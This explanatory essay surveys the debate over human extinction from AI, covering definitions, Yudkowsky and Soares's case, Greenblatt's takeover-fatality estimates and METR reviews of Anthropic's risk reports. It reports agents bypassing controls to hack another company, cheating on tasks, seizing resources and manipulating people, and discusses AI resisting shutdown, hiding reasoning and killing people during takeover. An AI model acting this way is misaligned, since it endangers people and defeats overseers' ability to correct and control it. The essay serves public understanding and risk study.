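# Human extinction from AI: whether it is plausible, and how the time horizon changes the judgement

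## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to discuss it

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause humans to die out. Some researchers who build AI think this could happen within a decade. Some other specialists expect people to survive under AI control, and others think extinction is too unlikely to be worth debating. The argument is decades old but reached a mass audience only in September 2026.

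On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at its rival OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. In a thread on X he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reprinted both posts. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or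 similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

These posts appeared within hours of one another and readers took them as one warning, but they make different claims. Coxon reported what colleagues think possible, with a time limit of three or four years and no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for only one outcome, by 2036. Marks covered the shortest period and the most broadly defined outcome. Press accounts blurred the claims further. The headline above Maxwell's report gives 10%, where Hubinger wrote more than 10%, and the opening paragraph adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is absent from Hubinger's post. A 10% chance of extinction if safeguards fail is a weaker claim than a 10% chance overall. Maxwell did report, as many retellings did not, that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and fears later systems that improve themselves.

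The mathematician Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Coxon's thread got more than 170 million views within days. Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public, and critics suspected that the thread was marketing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the extinction forecasts are badly mistaken, nevertheless wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that Coxon was acting in good faith and that many employees of the leading companies hold similar views. But their sincerity is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate of the risk is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

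An earlier warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who thinks the chance is 1% over a century could sign it, as could someone who expects everyone to be dead in ten years. The list of names is therefore good evidence that eminent people take the risk seriously, but poor evidence of how large they think it is.

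### Superintelligence and misalignment

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both of those nouns need explaining.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain that matters, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Lambert describes present systems as superhuman at some things, such as mathematics, but very limited in intuition and creativity. Most people who expect superintelligence soon expect it to come through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does AI research that produces a better system, which then does that research better still, and so on. The idea goes back at least to 1965. Klainerman recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that year that once people had built a machine of superhuman intelligence, they would never have to invent anything again.

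*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores well, but a system can score well while having learned something other than what its developers wanted. *Alignment* is the work of preventing misalignment.

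It can be hard to tell whether a system is misaligned, as an incident from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that people interpret this and similar cases differently. Anthropic at first described three break-ins by its own models as operational failures more than alignment failures. After finding a fourth, the company put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, still classes such events as security incidents, which better security practice might address. According to Hall, Coxon and Hubinger see them as early signs of something much larger.

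An AI can be misaligned without hating people or being conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may seek resources or try to keep running because both help it finish a task. They add that whether a capable AI does this depends on the system and its constraints. Disaster is also possible without misalignment, since a perfectly obedient system could help someone design a biological weapon.

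### Outcomes that are not extinction

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, responded sardonically to Marks's phrase "(or similarly bad outcomes)" by asking what could possibly be similarly bad. Writers on AI risk do have such outcomes in mind, but they often use one word for several of them.

*Human extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. If a few thousand people survive on remote islands, humanity is not extinct. Even if those survivors cannot have children, extinction does not occur until the last of them dies, a distinction that Sienicki and Sienicki draw explicitly. Extinction does not require anyone to be killed. It would also happen if everyone now alive lived happily and died of old age but no more babies were born, a scenario that a reader of the online essay *Levels of Doom* recalled from a poll.

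Forecasting studies define a *global catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. If an engineered virus killed a billion people in two years, it would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but more than seven billion people would still be alive. Even a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave some 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

In an *unrecoverable collapse*, humans survive, but civilisation falls and never recovers. For example, attacks could destroy power grids and supply chains so thoroughly that most people starve and the survivors' descendants farm by hand for as long as the species lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki would count a society as recovered even if its institutions and technologies were quite different from today's, provided that it could sustain a viable human future.

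*Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over the future. This can happen quietly. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems, with good results each time, until no election, strike or law could change the direction of events, even if people were richer than ever. People who delegate decisions are disempowered in this sense only if they have no realistic way to take those decisions back. The word is also used more loosely. In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed disempowerment among the *immediate* risks of AI, next to misinformation, and there it can hardly mean a permanent loss.

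An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems that do not share human aims come to govern the world, whether or not people die. These systems might kill everyone, or they might seize the armies and data centres and then leave most towns alone because the inhabitants no longer pose a threat. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the share of people who would die as an open question, separate from whether a takeover occurs, and notes that survivors would still be disempowered.

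The broadest term is *existential catastrophe*, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. It includes a permanent collapse into farming by hand. It also includes a future in which billions of people live prosperously but have lost control over their future, and with it most of what humanity might have become. Someone can therefore believe without contradiction that the chance of existential catastrophe is 20% and the chance of extinction is 1%.

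Common shorthand obscures these distinctions. "X-risk" usually means existential risk, but Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI. "P(doom)" is a person's probability of an AI disaster, and Scribner found that some people mean literal extinction by it while others include collapse or loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Neither figure comes with a date, and Amodei's phrase does not specify an outcome, so we cannot tell whether the two men disagree.

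Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported those words under a headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. But according to Axios, Christiano expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, and says that if this happens "most people could die". He describes those deaths only as a possibility, and they would fall short of extinction.

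Outcomes short of extinction also matter. *Levels of Doom* argues that many arguments for expecting extinction still hold, in weaker form, if AI systems care about humans just enough to keep some alive. An objection that defeats only the extinction claim therefore leaves much of the concern unanswered. The essay also cautions that many people already feel they have little influence over the world and are content, so they do not regard disempowerment as doom. Whether disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction is a disagreement about values, which better probability estimates will not settle.

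### Could it, would it, and by when

Even with the outcome fixed as extinction, "AI could kill everyone" may answer any of three questions.

*Could AI kill everyone?* The answer is yes if any physically possible chain of events leads from AI to a world without people. Sienicki and Sienicki say that in such a chain, a dangerous process must start, have real effects, and spread widely; attempts to stop it must fail; and after the resulting catastrophe, every means of survival or recovery must fail too. They insist that each link needs its own argument, since people live in many places and circumstances and some would probably adapt. For example, evidence that AI can cripple a power grid supports an early link but provides almost no evidence that every means of survival or recovery would fail.

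Whether AI would cause human extinction is a question of likelihood. The answer depends on what aims advanced systems turn out to have, how people use them, and whether anyone notices the danger in time to intervene. A person can accept that extinction from AI is possible and still think it about as unlikely as an asteroid strike.

*By when?* Coxon's limit was the end of the decade and Hubinger's was ten years. Other forecasts run to 2100, or have no limit.

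Two forecasters can give the same probability of extinction for quite different reasons. If extinction could come only through superintelligence, the chance of extinction by a given date is the chance that superintelligence exists by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it has killed everyone by then. Suppose one forecaster sees a 90% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 12% chance that, if it arrives, it kills everyone in that time. Another puts the first chance at 12% and the second at 90%. Both arrive at about an 11% chance of extinction, but the first thinks superintelligence is almost here and usually survivable, while the second thinks it is probably some way off and almost always fatal. Hubinger's post does not break its figure down in this way. *The Problem* (2024), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, treats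 the two parts separately. The researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

Different answers to these questions produce four main views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone soon after it appears. Others, including writers at Redwood Research, think AI could take control of the world and still leave many people alive. A third group considers more gradual outcomes than a sudden seizure of power, in which humanity dwindles over generations or gives way to successors, whether AI systems or altered human descendants. Sceptics consider extinction this century very unlikely. Lambert puts the probability so low that "it isn't worth discussing", but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously.

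## The view that superintelligent AI would soon kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's, every person on Earth will die. They do not claim that any existing AI system could end humanity. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found the case intriguing but unproven.

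The argument starts from the claim that developers cannot choose an AI's aims by training it. Whatever its aims, gathering resources and stopping people from interfering will probably help it achieve them. If it is far more capable than humans, it will win the conflict that follows. People then die because they are obstacles or because the AI uses up what they need to live.

### Training does not fix an AI's aims

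Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training produces billions of numbers that determine what a language model does, but nobody can work out what the model will do by reading them.

Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who survived and reproduced, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so. People today have inherited that taste, and it draws them to ice cream whether or not it helps them survive. Training might likewise reward an AI for being helpful but leave it with some other aim that happened to produce helpful behaviour during training. The difference would show only in circumstances that training did not cover.

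The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an AI has aims at all. He recalls recording a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in which his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects this was because he offered "little more than level-1 arguments", the kind that come to mind first and that the other side answered long ago.

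In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish to answer the objection that only a conscious being can have aims. Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and they call this "wanting" to win, whether or not the program feels anything. Training for success produces such behaviour because a program that protects its queen wins more games. The example deals with the objection, but it gives less support to the claim that an AI would pursue aims beyond its task, since Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program. The agents that companies now build to pursue goals in the outside world with little supervision are better examples for that claim. Gowers read the book within a day in autumn 2026 and thought it better than he had expected, though he remains too uncertain to recommend any position on the risk.

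Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the model and change what they reward, and have customers and laws to satisfy. Recent models give this objection some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want. But he remained very worried about future systems.

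Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with today's models may not carry over to more powerful ones, because an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on the early tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Much of their argument depends on a clean break between the two situations, which Kraus sees no clear reason in the book to expect. Developers get only one attempt if capability jumps past the point of danger, but if it rises gradually, they can learn from each generation's failures and use the models to help align the next ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this help would be enough, because they think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust and people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

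### Resources and interference

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It would prove more with extra computers and electricity, and fewer if its developers switched it off or retrained it to pursue a different goal. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and resist interference, and so does an AI with almost any other open-ended goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

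The reasoning is much weaker for an AI that wants only to book one flight and then stop. Even an AI with unlimited ambitions might do better by obeying people or trading with them, as long as they can punish it for seizing things. So under this premise, an AI has a motive for conflict mainly when it expects to win.

The incidents of summer 2026 provide some evidence for this view. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, two months before they hacked other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks, obtain resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality. In a similar incident at Anthropic, AI agents manipulated people. These cases show that agents can seek resources and access that their developers never meant them to have. They are weaker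 evidence for the "alien" purposes that the book predicts, because an agent that cheats to get a good score is pursuing something close to what its training rewarded, which is very different from aiming to kill people.

### Whether the AI would win

MIRI's researchers see no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Machines also have hardware advantages. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains.

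Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and covers the Earth with power plants.

Go is a favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. Research in biology or engineering needs experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the gains in speed could be very large, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent the self-replicating microscopic factories in the story. He also points out that Sable succeeds only because many people fail. Its developers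 do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its attacks on human hackers. In reality, other AI systems could monitor a machine like Sable or fight it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such systems to side with one another against us, while Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent that.

Events have since borne out part of this criticism. When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, but almost nobody is worried about Sable. In reality, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, on 8 September 2026, and by then the public had heard a great deal about misbehaving agents. Later that month, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. AI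 can evidently do mathematics at about this level before it can overpower humanity, and people have noticed the danger earlier than they do in the story, though they may still do too little about it.

Klainerman disputes the premise on different grounds, doubting that AI will improve itself to anything like this level. He grants that one system, AlphaEvolve, has improved algorithms used in training its own language model, but he compares such results to chemists' attempts to create life. Chemists have made many of a cell's components but cannot assemble them into a self-sustaining cell. He expects humans to supply the fundamental new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

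The comparison is a useful warning against extrapolating from components, but we can't use it to estimate how long the missing step will take in AI. Evidence from inside Anthropic makes the step look less remote. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined non-public data on how much the company's models were speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

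### Why extinction, and why soon

Defeated peoples usually survive because their conquerors want workers or taxpayers, and need food and breathable air themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think these needs would not protect humanity from a superintelligence, which could use robots for labour and keep running on a planet where nothing grew. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, they say the AI would most likely use up the Earth pursuing some goal. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems care nothing for people and take the world's resources for themselves, "we tend to die as a side effect".

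Holders of this view expect extinction, not merely defeat, because they think a superintelligent AI would change the whole planet's surface or atmosphere. People on remote islands might survive a war or a pandemic, but they could not survive such a change. The AI might also kill people because they could interfere with it, for example by trying to build a rival superintelligence. Critics reply that sparing people might take almost none of an AI's resources. A commenter on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than 99%.

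In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their title expresses complete certainty, comparing it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They are still very confident. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus considers premature.

People who hold this view expect extinction within years of superintelligence because such an AI could think thousands of times faster than people, could copy itself in minutes and would gain nothing by giving them time to respond. The strongest reason to expect a delay is that AI needs chips and electricity, which for now depend on human workers. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI which killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. That would protect people only until robots could do the work. How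 soon they could do so depends on how quickly a superintelligence could build mines and factories, so the dispute about the speed of physical research matters here too.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure when superintelligence will arrive. In the book they say only that someone will build it "at some point", because companies are trying to, AI could speed up the research, and no law of physics forbids it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, and that he has stopped saving for retirement. These odds are lower than his confidence in the book's thesis because superintelligence could arrive later, or governments could prevent it.

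### Irving's 50%

In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. He added that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The deaths could come after that period.

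According to a summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving lists the abilities an AI would need: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among agents. He considers these very close to abilities that companies already train for. His case therefore requires much less new technology than the story of Sable. But these abilities better explain how an AI might take control than how the last survivors would die.

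Irving does not claim that his figure is precise. He uses it to mean that several fundamental debates about AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now. But open debates do not by themselves imply even odds. The chance of disaster could be far below 50% if it requires the worse answer to be true in several debates at once, or far above 50% if the worse answer in any one of them would be enough.

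Irving's 50% is also not directly comparable with the book's thesis, which is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. His estimate has to allow for the chance that nobody does.

### Other ways in which AI might kill everyone

A single rogue AI is only one possibility. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by asking who, if anyone, intends to kill. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced on receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was turning to AI safety. He and Andrew Critch tell one story for each class:

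| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics. Farming pays less than covering the land with solar panels, and people starve. |
| States | Automated armies retaliate under rigid rules until border clashes become a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a disease. |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity gone uses AI to prepare its attacks. |
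| AI systems | AI systems take control, keep the survivors comfortable until the economy can run without them, and then kill them. |

The classes are exhaustive because any mass killing is either intended or not, and an intention must belong to someone or something. They do not indicate how likely each kind of killing is, but they show that several routes to mass killing would remain even if an AI perfectly obeyed its owners, since states, companies and terrorists could all use it. The deaths that Soares expects do not all fall into one class. If an AI killed people because they might resist, the deaths would count as intentional killing by AI, but if it starved them by using their land, without intending any deaths, they would belong in the first row.

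Critch and Tsimerman define *omnicide* as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is broader than extinction. In their scenarios, a war between states kills almost everyone and a conflict between companies and governments kills most people, so neither necessarily ends in extinction. They also leave out extinction through falling births, because it is slower and kills nobody.

### Evidence from current models

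The best evidence about present danger comes from companies' own assessments and from outsiders who check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment running undetected through the company's models is very unlikely. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Anthropic also said it might be wrong, because models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. The possibility of sudden change is similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for distrusting early tests.

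In October, three METR researchers reviewed this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

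The findings of Jurkovic and colleagues are therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026, but will become less so as models become more capable. Scribner cites a similar judgement from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept both findings, since they never claimed that current systems could kill everyone.

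This makes their thesis hard to test in advance. If good behaviour by weak models is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, bad behaviour should not count for much either, except to show that developers cannot yet reliably control what they train. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even over a period of months.

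## The view that AI could take control and leave many people alive

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI takeover and human extinction as almost the same event. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thinks an AI could well take over and leave billions of people alive. In notes from 2025, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people then living, and puts the chance that it would kill everyone at about 25%.

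The figure of one half is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast that four billion people will die. A 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does would give the same average.

Greenblatt's figures depend partly on his definitions. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, rather than buying it from people in deals that the AIs mostly keep. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. But he does not count people who agree to be *uploaded*, which means continuing as a computer simulation of their own brain. If everyone agreed to this, he would not call humanity extinct, even though no living *Homo sapiens* would remain.

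### Three ways a takeover could kill people

People could die in the takeover itself. An AI might release a disease because a weakened humanity is easier to defeat, and failed attempts by other AIs might kill many people. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is fairly weak, since it would have fewer ways to be sure of winning. But an AI may want human allies for a while. He guesses that the takeover would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, assuming what follows does not kill everyone anyway.

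He considers the industrial expansion that comes afterwards the greatest danger. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks an AI with no reason at all to keep people alive would kill everyone as it used up the planet, perhaps boiling the oceans. He puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction, and estimates that it kills about 30% of people on average.

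An AI might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Humans feature heavily in the data that AI systems learn from, so training could leave a system with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would probably drop such specific preferences. He estimates an 8% chance that this motive leads to many deaths and a 4% chance that it leads to extinction.

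The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to about half.

Greenblatt has revised these estimates more than once. In 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it kills everyone at two thirds of that, or one in three. He later lowered both. After readers criticised the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If that last figure covers expansion alone, as his wording suggests, his total for extinction is back near one in three. He himself called the notes "pretty low-effort". The figures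 are most useful for showing which steps his argument depends on, and the most important is the claim that an AI would make a very small sacrifice to keep people alive.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

Yudkowsky, who rejects Greenblatt's conclusion, has given a clear example of how small the price might be. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and people ask it to leave a gap so that daylight still reaches the Earth. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km and its distance from the Sun about 150 million km. The share of sunlight that falls on the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

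πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,400 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 0.00000000045

The gap would therefore reduce the AI's power by less than half a billionth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune.

An AI that means to spread to other galaxies would probably lose mainly time by keeping people alive, because it would have to build shelters and move people into them before it wrecked the environment. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. A patient AI would then lose well under a billionth of everything it could ever reach. The survivors could therefore be living in shelters on an Earth whose oceans had boiled. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Running everyone as uploads might take a trillionth.

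An AI might give up the few resources needed to keep people alive because it cares about them slightly. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would spend more on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

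The other possible reason for AI to spare people is trade, but people would have little to sell. Yudkowsky compares the idea to getting the $77 from Arnault in exchange for a single biscuit, which Arnault can buy more cheaply elsewhere. Economists' standard argument that a weaker party can still gain from trade does not show that people would survive, because it assumes that the weaker party goes on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

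Greenblatt therefore considers who else might reward an AI for keeping humans alive. Aliens whom the AI meets later might do so. He also takes seriously *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might spend some of its resources on what our AI wants, if our AI is the kind that spares its makers. Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of his hope that an AI would have slight concern for humans comes from trade, and 40% from the AI's own preferences.

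Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive at about 85%. He sees a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that it would lose a great deal from even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing to expand, and none could risk slowing down. Or the AI might fail to act, as large organisations often fail to do things that take few resources but matter very little to them. Together these figures give roughly a 70% chance that a small reason exists and is enough. He raises the odds slightly because he also sees a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger reason, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people.

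The trade argument is by far the more speculative part. It requires some other party that cares whether humans survive, and an AI that takes the prospect of payment seriously before it has killed anyone. Soares has granted that an AI might store people's brains as data and sell them to aliens, but he doubts that people are hoping for this when they ask why an AI would not just leave them alone.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

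Almost nobody in this dispute denies that an AI could spare humanity using little of its resources. According to a transcript of a question session on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. He thinks developers would find it as hard to produce an AI that cared that little as one that cared fully, just as somebody must write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally.

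Christiano and Greenblatt doubt the comparison, because human kindness towards weaker creatures also appeared without anyone designing it. But humans are a single example, and one reader of Greenblatt's notes objected to generalising from it.

Another reader objected that a weak preference may get no resources at all. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless they also want variety. An AI might likewise prefer a living humanity to an empty Earth, other things being equal, and still prefer an extra galaxy to a living humanity. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars.

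Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI really will give up a billionth of whatever it has. He thinks this is quite natural, since even people who want to do as much good as possible would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for a galaxy. His critic agreed that people often care in this way but thought it a bad description of agents produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results.

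The objection considerably weakens the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few of its resources. That makes survival likely only if the AI weighs those resources against everything it has. If it instead looks for the best use of each galaxy, it will choose whatever it values most over people. The behaviour of present systems doesn't show which way a superintelligence would reason. An AI could also care just as slightly about so many other things that saving humanity would have to compete with all of them.

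### What an AI might want instead of living people

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even real concern for humans would probably go wrong. Just as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still change it. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. Or it might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples to show that an AI could care slightly about humans in many ways, few of which people would welcome.

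A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might settle for an imitation of humans that takes fewer resources, as a child who wants a pet may be content with a plush toy.

Greenblatt answers that most people would regard being edited or uploaded against their will as a kind of death, and that an AI with any respect for their wishes could find this out. Since keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources, he sees little reason for the AI to edit or upload them instead. This argument is persuasive if the AI cares about what people want, but not if it merely likes having something humanlike around.

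Several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples leave people alive. In one, an AI governs humanity for tens of thousands of years by the moral standards of the 2020s. That would be a grim loss of freedom, but not extinction. Their argument gives more reason to doubt that people would have a good future under AI than to doubt that they would survive. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about life after a takeover. It argues that AIs with even a slight regard for human welfare would probably leave people permanently without power but free to live as well as fairly modest resources allow. It places the remaining danger of extinction in the transition, before AIs are secure.

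### Whether survivors would be a threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever in case they built a rival. Christiano replied that an advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thought it could spare even several superintelligent guards for every person.

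Those replies work for an AI that has already taken control. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity is still vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival systems. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that such an AI would do best to release an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep its power stations running. On this view, people survive only if one AI leaps so far ahead that they pose no threat to it, and Greenblatt is among those who think a sudden leap is unlikely.

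Greenblatt responded by comparing an AI takeover to a coup, which usually kills a small share of a country's population because bloodshed provokes resistance. His readers pointed out that people who stage coups want a nation to rule, or at least foreign buyers for its minerals, and an AI might want neither. He conceded that indiscriminate killing could help an AI more than it helps a general. But an AI could build up its power slowly. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a takeover, killing people early would only have invited a stronger response, and by the end killing them made almost no difference to the AI's prospects.

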